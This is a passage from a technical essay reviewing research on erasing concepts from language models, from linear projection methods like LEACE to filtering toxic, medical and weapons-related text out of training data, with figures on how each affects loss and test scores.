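If the dependent skills are rare in the test text, the loss may look much the same in every row.

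### Projecting out a concept

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To find a concept in these vectors, researchers label the tokens, for example as nouns or verbs, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. The classifier's weights, one for each number in the vector, define a direction along which the labels differ. Researchers can erase what the classifier found by "projecting out" that direction, which means subtracting each vector's component along it. For example, projecting out the direction (1, 0) turns the vector (3, 4) into (0, 4). The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered vectors, and the researchers measure how its predictions change.

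In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this to BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words. A single direction rarely holds all the information about a concept, so they trained a new classifier after each projection and stopped when the classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. The table shows the share of hidden words BERT predicted correctly.

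| Erased information | Before | After erasure | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Where phrases start | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical relations between words | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Part of speech clearly mattered, because erasing it did much more harm than erasing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is inconclusive, because erasing them removed so many directions that removing the same number at random did equal damage.

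A classifier could identify the starts of phrases with 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet removing that information from the last layer barely affected BERT's predictions. Finding a concept inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

The average also hid large differences between kinds of words. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns and from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate".

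Erasing a concept can also remove other information that correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered completely when they restored part of speech, but reached only 20 per cent when they restored grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had destroyed much more than the researchers intended.

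They also found signs that later layers can replace erased information. When they erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all the words visible, classifiers at later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than before, so those layers had largely rebuilt the information. They rebuilt much less of it when the word itself was hidden. After an erasure at the second layer, accuracy at later layers was between 33 and 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for guessing.

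### What it costs to erase grammar

The repeated projections remove more than they need to. *LEACE* (2023) provides an exact formula for a much smaller change. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the vectors for every label have the same average. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average output for a group, such as nouns, equals its output for that group's average vector. If nouns and verbs have the same average vector, the classifier's average output is the same for both. Individual outputs can still vary around that average, but under any convex loss, including cross-entropy, this variation can't lower the average loss.

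LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here x is a vector and E[X] is the average vector. W rescales the vectors so that all directions vary equally and independently, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, the formula removes 17 directions. The older method removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the information.

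The researchers then erased part of speech at every layer of several language models that predict the next token. They measured loss in bits per byte, where a byte is about one character of English.

| Model | Original | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL (an older method) | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
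| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

The last column gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. Compared with that predictor, context lowered LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.21 bits per byte, and erasing part of speech raised it again by 1.04. At four characters per token, that increase is about 4 bits per token, roughly 2,000 times the loss reduction from the concept in our earlier example. Because erasing part of speech raises loss so much, this experiment provides little evidence about concepts that have only a small effect on loss.

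Some of the increase came from disrupting the network rather than from the missing information. After the erasure, Pythia 6.9B was 0.91 bits per byte worse than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had adapted to the erasure could have used those frequencies too, so at least 0.91 bits of the 2.93-bit increase must come from disruption. The amount of disruption also depends on the erasure method. SAL erased the same concept from LLaMA 7B but raised its loss by 2.55 bits per byte, about two and a half times as much as LEACE did.

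The size of the part removed is a poor guide to the damage. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, switched off seven of the roughly 1.1 billion neurons in Llama-3.3-70B, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.4 to 3.9 million, an increase in loss of about 19 bits per token. In a related model, switching off two critical neurons left "Paris" as the most likely answer to a question about the capital of France, but switching off a third cut its probability from 46 per cent to 0.0005 per cent. Failures this large would show up immediately in average loss.

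*LEACE* also tests a different skill. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used those representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while a measure of the gap in how the classifier treated men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered representations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. The retrained classifier probably used other clues that correlate with gender, which would make this a case of substitution.

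The researchers said in 2023 that LEACE still needed tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with measures of behaviour as well as loss. LEACE also guarantees only that linear classifiers can't find the concept, so a network may still recover it nonlinearly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main general eraser, distinguishes between erasing a concept across all the data and erasing it within each category of a task. If a concept raises a feature's value in chemistry text and lowers it equally in history text, and the two subjects are equally common, its average effect is zero and LEACE doesn't erase it. A model that can identify the subject of the text can still recover the concept.

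### Removing what matters least on average

A developer might try to avoid harming a model by removing only the parts that hardly affect its average loss. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, when they tried to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from reciting passages of its training text.

Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. For a small change to a well-trained model,

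rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of change)²

Each memorised passage depends on precise settings of the weights, so curvature is high for that passage in some directions. Different passages depend on different directions, so when the researchers averaged curvature over a large body of text, it was low in those directions and stayed high in the directions that many texts depend on. In three late layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest average curvature, which together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

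The share of memorised passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which is an increase in loss of 0.26 bits per token. Scores on logical reasoning stayed between 95 and 106 per cent of their original level, and the model answered questions from a supplied text almost as well as before. But it kept only 74 to 86 per cent of its score on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics.

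The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. On one problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score barely changed. The edit also reduced recall of facts, especially rare ones. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, but the model could still name the largest cities of most countries.

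This is good evidence that parts of a network can matter little to average loss but a lot to a recognisable skill. It doesn't show that arithmetic depends on memorised passages. Merullo and colleagues say the model may have memorised sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. In either case, small changes to the weights involved would have little effect on average loss.

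### Leaving out toxic text

Developers can also remove a concept by leaving it out of the training data, so the model can adapt from the start. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a test of this on 1.5-billion-parameter models. The researchers filtered web text with a toxicity classifier, trained a model on what remained, and then fine-tuned it to recognise toxic text. Its score was the percentage of the time it ranked a toxic passage above a harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

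The strictest filter kept 61 per cent of the text. On one difficult set of hate speech, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, even though the model had been fine-tuned on the task. On another set it fell by less than a point. As intended, the filtered model also wrote much less toxic text.

After a filter removed toxic documents from the training text, scores on unrelated questions fell by an average of 2.7 per cent. The loss of good writing is a more likely cause than the smaller amount of training text, which the researchers note could explain the fall. Toxic documents were longer than average and scored higher for quality, partly because books contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. When a different filter removed low-quality text, it kept only 46 per cent of the data, yet average scores on the same kinds of questions rose by 0.7 per cent. The fall after toxicity filtering is therefore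 weak evidence that those skills depended on knowing about toxicity.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by keeping the clean text the same and adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried to make each one-billion-parameter model less toxic by steering it, which means shifting its internal vectors away from the direction that represents toxicity. The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one trained on text that was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text in nats per token.

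| Steering | Clean model: loss | Clean model: toxicity | 4chan model: loss | 4chan model: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 41.4 | 2.62 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 2.63 | 36.3 | 2.65 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 2.72 | 28.3 | 2.85 | 8.2 |
| Strong | 2.88 | 19.8 | 3.23 | 2.6 |

Leaving out the toxic text slightly lowered the loss on ordinary text, and average scores on eight general tests were about the same (52 per cent for the clean model and 51 for the model trained with the toxic text). A developer looking only at these results would miss that weak steering worked much less well on the clean model. The clean model was also more toxic when the two steered models had similar losses. Strong steering left it with a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8, while medium steering left the other model with a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2.

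Li and colleagues explain this with a small network that had more features to represent than dimensions. A feature overlapped less with others as it became more common in the training data. The 4chan model probably had a more distinct representation of toxicity, which made it easier to change without disturbing anything else. If so, a concept that a model has rarely seen may be harder to erase cleanly. But when toxic text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, steered models became more toxic again.

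### Leaving out code

Training on code affects some skills with no obvious link to programming. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained 374-million-parameter models on different mixtures of code and English, with five models for each mixture. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. In the other, they kept the English at 132 billion tokens and added code.

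Models trained on more code were better at arithmetic and at translating sentences into a formal notation, including sentences that combined familiar words in new ways. But more code could make models worse at tasks about grammar, word structure and facts about the world. Removing code would therefore probably damage some skills and improve others. In a concurrent paper, Aryabumi and colleagues also studied how code affects reasoning, keeping the amount of training data fixed.

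A small average change can hide larger gains and losses. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* removed code and mathematics, which made up 19 per cent of the data, from one model's training text. The model's average score on question answering fell by 0.1 per cent, but its score on common-sense questions fell by 5.8 per cent and its score on one set of deliberately altered questions rose by 4.4 per cent.

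Removing code lowered the common-sense score, but so did removing other kinds of data. The score fell by 5.9 per cent when biomedical papers were removed and by 4.4 per cent when Wikipedia, only 2 per cent of the data, was removed, so the effect wasn't specific to code. Without these comparisons, the result would have looked as if common sense depended on code.

### Matching the loss

Erasing a concept from a trained model has the same problem, because any damage that clearly raises the loss will probably lower many scores. As with filtered training data, the solution is to compare the edited model with a control that has the same loss but was damaged in an unrelated way.

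Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent on some skill. It scores 60 per cent after a concept is removed, while a control with the same prediction loss scores 68 per cent. General damage then explains about 2 of the 10 lost points, and the choice of concept explains the other 8.

The random erasures described above match the number of directions erased, not the loss, so they don't provide this control. Random erasure left LLaMA 7B's loss at 0.69 bits per byte, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. This difference shows that part of speech matters to prediction, but not whether LEACE harmed other skills more than any other change that raised the loss as much. A researcher could erase more random directions until the losses matched, then compare the two models' reasoning.

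Random damage is a flawed control, though. Wang and Bagci found that it destroys insecurely stored skills first, so a model that had lost a concept might seem intact compared with a randomly damaged one. A fairer comparison would be to remove an unrelated concept with the same bit value, ideally repeating the test with several concepts. Both models should also get the same retraining, so that each has an equal opportunity to develop substitutes for what was lost.

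Merullo and colleagues came close to this control by comparing their edit with another method, Balanced Subnet, at a similar perplexity. Balanced Subnet switches off individual weights to raise the loss on chosen memorised passages while keeping it low on other text.

| | Original | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss (bits per token) | – | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
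| General knowledge from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| The same, with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Correct order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

Balanced Subnet raised the loss slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it did much less damage to mathematics and much more to performance on the questions about sport and adjectives. Per bit of extra loss, the curvature edit lowered the GSM8K score by about four times as many points as Balanced Subnet did. A developer could not have told from the rise in loss which of these skills the model had lost.

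Both methods target memorised text, so neither is an unrelated control for the other. Balanced Subnet often makes the model output nonsense when given a memorised passage, which suggests cruder damage. The comparison covers one model with one chosen version of each edit, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Across eleven of the researchers' tests, the curvature edit lowered the average score by 6.4 points and Balanced Subnet lowered it by 2.5. Huang and colleagues' slope across separately trained models would predict larger falls, of about 14 and 17 points. That slope comes from different tests and text, so the comparison is rough. Still, neither edit seems to have done more overall damage than its rise in loss would predict, even though damage to particular skills was disproportionate.

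An increase of 0.26 bits is also 130 times the value of the concept in our earlier example. For a concept that adds so little to prediction, a clear fall in an unrelated skill would be out of proportion, even without a matched control. Such a fall is hard to measure in practice. If a model's answers before and after a removal differ on 5 per cent of questions, a researcher needs about 4,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point fall. Most individual skills that a developer might worry about don't have a test that long.

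## Is dangerous knowledge cheap in bits, and can it be removed cheaply?

A fact saves a language model more bits the more often it helps predict ordinary text. The harm it could do depends instead on who uses it and for what. Football results probably save a model far more bits than anything about weapons does, because people write about football constantly, but nobody could use them to cause a disaster. Knowledge that would help someone make a weapon is rare in ordinary text because few people have it, and many of those who do have reasons not to publish it.

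Suppose that such knowledge matters at one token in 100,000, and that a model without it has a loss 1 bit higher at each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by 0.00001 bits per token, which is a two-hundredth of the value of the concept in our earlier example. At the 2026 rate of improvement on OpenAI's test text, loss falls by 0.00001 bits per token in about 23 minutes. With the floor assumed earlier and an exponent of 0.15, the increase is equivalent to losing about 0.05 per cent of training compute.

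Removing the knowledge therefore need not raise general loss much. A model could lose all of it and predict everything else as well as before. For the same reason, unchanged general loss is not evidence that a removal worked. A developer who can measure average loss only to within 0.001 bits per token could not tell a 50-bit rise in loss on the relevant tokens from no rise.

These low figures apply only to the knowledge itself. A real removal method may also remove similar but harmless knowledge, or leave some of the target behind, and it takes experiments to find out how much. Several of the experiments below remove a harmless substitute, such as general biology or medicine. These substitutes are thousands of times as common as the knowledge in our example.

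### Do models learn such rare knowledge at all?

A model might never learn a piece of knowledge that lowers the average loss very little, and a developer would then have nothing to remove. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this with invented biographies, each giving a person's date and city of birth, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture.

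A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of its training text or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30 per cent. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20 per cent, the model still got almost every question wrong after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The accuracy of larger models began to climb at smaller shares.

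Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited storage. Suppose a fact takes 10 bits to store and saves 10 bits whenever the text calls for it. If the text calls for it at a share *f* of tokens, each bit of storage spent on the fact lowers the average loss by *f* bits. The model could instead use that storage to predict other text slightly better. The loss on other text falls as a power law in the model's capacity M, with constants A and α, so the gain from one more bit of storage shrinks as the model grows. For facts that make up a small part of the text, a model that uses its capacity as well as possible stores a fact only if, approximately,

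f > αA / M^(α+1)

To check this, the researchers trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared in the training data at very different frequencies. The threshold frequency fell in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the formula predicted from the loss curve. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Similarly, larger published models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could answer questions about less popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page visits, although the rate of improvement with size varied between families.

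The same jump appeared when Gu and colleagues taught models to calculate the slope of a line, so it isn't limited to facts. They expect the jump to be less sharp for a real subject, which mixes easy and difficult material, but still to occur for each piece of knowledge.

Suppose the one token in 100,000 in our example is spread evenly over 10,000 facts. Each fact appears once in a billion tokens, or 10,000 times in a training set of ten trillion. A small model may learn none of them, however long it trains, while a much larger one learns them all. Researchers therefore have to test removal on a model large enough to have learned the knowledge, as with the skills that appear only below a certain loss.

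The threshold also affects how well an imperfect filter works. If a filter removes nine in ten of the passages that teach a fact, the fact becomes ten times as rare, which may stop a given model from learning it. The measured exponent implies that a model about seven times as large would still learn the fact from the remaining passages.

### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier restored the flagged documents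 it judged harmless, so only 5 per cent were removed. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts about facts that are related to weapons but relatively harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, where random guessing would score 25, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the choices from the model and compared the probability it gave to each answer separately.

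On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered the scores further. Filtering had only minor effects on general tests that included high-school and college biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no net loss outside biology.

This is good evidence that a developer can remove a narrow subject from a model of moderate size without obvious damage to the rest, but weaker evidence that nothing else was lost. The filters removed a lot of text, and the researchers warn that this may have affected the models in ways that standard tests don't cover. A general exam would probably not detect the loss of a narrow skill that relied on some of the removed documents.

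In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) targeted a wider range of information, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a chosen score. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

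Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Scores did not drop significantly on prose, code, mathematics, general exam questions, or harmless questions about chemistry and biology. A stricter filter lowered scores mainly in chemistry and biology.

The researchers measured perplexity on prose and code, and it barely changed. A developer looking only at those figures could not have told whether the filter had removed all of the dangerous knowledge, a third of it or none. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little of this knowledge to lose. A stronger model would have been a more demanding test.

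Choosing which documents to remove was difficult. Of the classifiers Anthropic tried, a large model with written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

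### Confining a subject to removable parts

Document filters work poorly on harmless articles that contain a few sentences on the target subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a different approach, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units for biology.

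When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved parts could change. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles in the normal way. After training, they deleted the biology knowledge by setting the reserved parts to zero.

The method tolerates some mislabelled text, because training on biology in an unlabelled article mostly changes the parts of the model that already handle biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about a million tokens of it.

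For the Wikipedia model, they compared their method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute-equivalent loss for each kind of text. A negative figure means the model predicted that text better than the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
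|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Both filters improved prediction on general subjects, because the researchers kept the amount of training fixed and more of it went to the remaining text. The filtered models predicted biology no better than an unfiltered model trained with a twentieth of the compute or less, but the last column shows only the improvement on general subjects.

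The milder filter left the articles on medicine and chemistry in place, so the 7 per cent decline in these neighbouring subjects suggests that the biology articles had been helping the model predict them. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, but it harmed performance in the neighbouring subjects much more than the milder filter did.

These results are all averages, so the rise could have come from a few biology tokens with extreme losses, with most of the subject left intact. Shilov and colleagues checked for this and found instead that gradient masking had moderately raised the loss on many tokens. This makes it more likely that the model lost biology broadly, but it doesn't show which questions the model could no longer answer. The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP.

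*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. Each layer has a large core and a small extra module for each restricted subject. When the model trains on text about one of these subjects, it can use the core, but training updates only that subject's module. A developer can later keep or delete each subject's modules, so one training run with four restricted subjects produces 16 versions of the model.

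Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* tests this method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as leaving the text out of training, and general performance did not suffer. This held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with size. These results all concern next-token prediction and don't show how well the models could carry out tasks in the four subjects.

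### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from training text token by token while trying to preserve biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents were unrelated to medicine. Removing whole documents would therefore miss many medical passages and discard a lot of non-medical text.

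They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the models could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the models never saw it. The second version was more effective, and the largest model trained this way used about 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the factor was about 30, similar to the factors of 20 and 25 implied by Shilov and colleagues' results for their two filters.

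The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks. The smallest model in the series used roughly a 900th of the largest one's compute, so the researchers probably had to extend the unfiltered models' loss curve beyond the models they trained. It is clearer that both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. One likely reason is that larger unfiltered models learned more medicine, while the filtered ones had little to learn it from.

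This kind of training directly affects the loss on medical tokens, so a high medical loss could overstate how much knowledge is missing. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models with questions. On two medical exams, the models trained without medical tokens did little better than guessing. Their answers to common health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them defined a cold as a temperature below 0°C. The sentence was fluent, so it would be hard to detect the missing knowledge from the loss on ordinary text.

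Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 per cent. For any given rise in medical loss, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing documents did. But removing more tokens also raised the loss on everything else.

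Filtering became much less effective when labelling errors increased slightly, and about ten times less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. Gu and colleagues' threshold is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

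Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text did not make it harder to teach a model to decline medical questions. After this training, the model that had never seen medical tokens declined about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, a model trained on some abusive text was easier to steer away from toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training text, so leaving out that text has a more lasting effect.

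### Where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

The main objection to removal is that much of biology and medicine can be used for both good and harm. If a developer filters out only text directly about weapons, a capable model may be able to work out some of what is missing from ordinary science. If the developer filters more widely, the model becomes less useful to doctors and researchers. Anthropic calls this an open problem and says that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

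Removing knowledge needed at one token in 100,000 causes only a small increase in average loss if the removal affects only those tokens. If a developer had to remove a subject the size of Wikipedia's biology section, which is 3.7 per cent of the text, 1 extra bit of loss at each of those tokens would raise the average by 0.037 bits, or 3,700 times the increase in our example.

Even that figure would understate how much worse off people who use the subject would be. Average loss is a poor guide to both the good and the harm that knowledge does. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, kept their scores on most subjects but were useless for health advice.

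The amount of useful knowledge a developer loses depends partly on how accurate the filter is. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. Removing everything it flagged would therefore discard more harmless documents than harmful ones. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the loss by replacing some of the removed documents with scientific documents that the classifier had approved. They regard better classification as an engineering problem, which is plausible when the harmful and harmless subjects are clearly separate. But no classifier can filter out a danger without losing a treatment described in the same paragraph.

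A developer could also keep two versions of a model and give the more knowledgeable one only to approved users. The removable modules allow this, since a laboratory could receive a model with the virology module still in place. With selective gradient masking, approved users could receive the model as it was before deletion, but under the strictest form of the method that model learned biology poorly, with a compute-equivalent loss of 85 per cent. Looser versions let the model learn more biology, and deletion still removed most of it. Keeping two versions would spare approved users most of the drawbacks of removal, but the developer would have to decide whom to approve.

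### Do the tests measure misuse?

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of whether a model knows certain facts. Real misuse might also require practical judgement, tool use and help over a long project, which the test doesn't cover. A model could therefore score no better than guessing and still help with parts of the work that the questions leave out. It could also score well and be of little help to someone who lacked the other skills.

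An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that test scores can be misleading. They trained filtered models on text containing false information about the dangerous subject, expecting this to suppress the models' knowledge further. Instead, the models' test scores often rose. The false text could hardly have taught them the right answers, and the researchers think it made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

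Someone can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or through later training. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models regained it far more slowly than models whose developers had suppressed it after training.

Knowledge tests can also understate the protection gained by removing knowledge, because failure at one essential step can stop a whole project. Suppose a harmful project has 20 essential steps, and a person with a model's help succeeds at each of them 95 per cent of the time. The chance of completing the project is 36 per cent. If removing some knowledge from the model cuts success at one step to 5 per cent, the chance of completing the project falls to about 2 per cent. The score on a test that covered all 20 steps equally would fall only from 95 to 90.5 per cent.

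Even an incomplete filter could be useful. If a dangerous task had 20 steps, each depending on a different fact, and a filter independently removed each fact with a probability of one third, the chance that all 20 facts would survive is about 1 in 3,300. For the same reason, small losses of reliability at each step greatly reduce the chance of completing long, useful tasks.

The calculation assumes that nothing can replace the missing step. A person who already knows the fact, or can find it in a library, loses nothing when it is removed from the model. Someone who can see that a step has failed can try again, and with a 5 per cent chance of success each time would need 20 attempts on average. If several methods reach the same end, a filter has to block all of them. Removal probably gives the most protection against people who depend on the model for most of what they know, and when mistakes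 are expensive or hard to detect. These experiments didn't measure that protection, because they tested models on questions and text, not people carrying out projects.

The same reasoning applies to legitimate work. A vaccine project may also have 20 essential steps, and a filter that removes the knowledge needed for one of them could harm the project far more than a small fall in a biology score suggests. In most of these experiments, scores in neighbouring subjects fell slightly, so a test of long scientific tasks would be more informative than another exam.

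### What developers have reported

Some companies already filter training text for commercial models. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, from the training data for a model whose weights anyone can download, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Fortune also reports that companies avoid giving details of their pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found several other developers that mentioned filtering, but none that said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

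In 2026, Anthropic said it had not used removable modules in any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. It said it safeguarded its current models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. These safeguards leave the knowledge in the model, so someone who gets past them can still reach it.

Apart from Anthropic's "medium" model, whose size is undisclosed, the largest models in these published experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. If Gu and colleagues' exponent held that far, a model 100 times as large could learn facts about 200 times as rare, including some that remain in only a few passages after filtering. A developer would need to train filtered and unfiltered models at that size, and measure both on the forget domain itself, to find out whether removal still works and how much it reduces performance.
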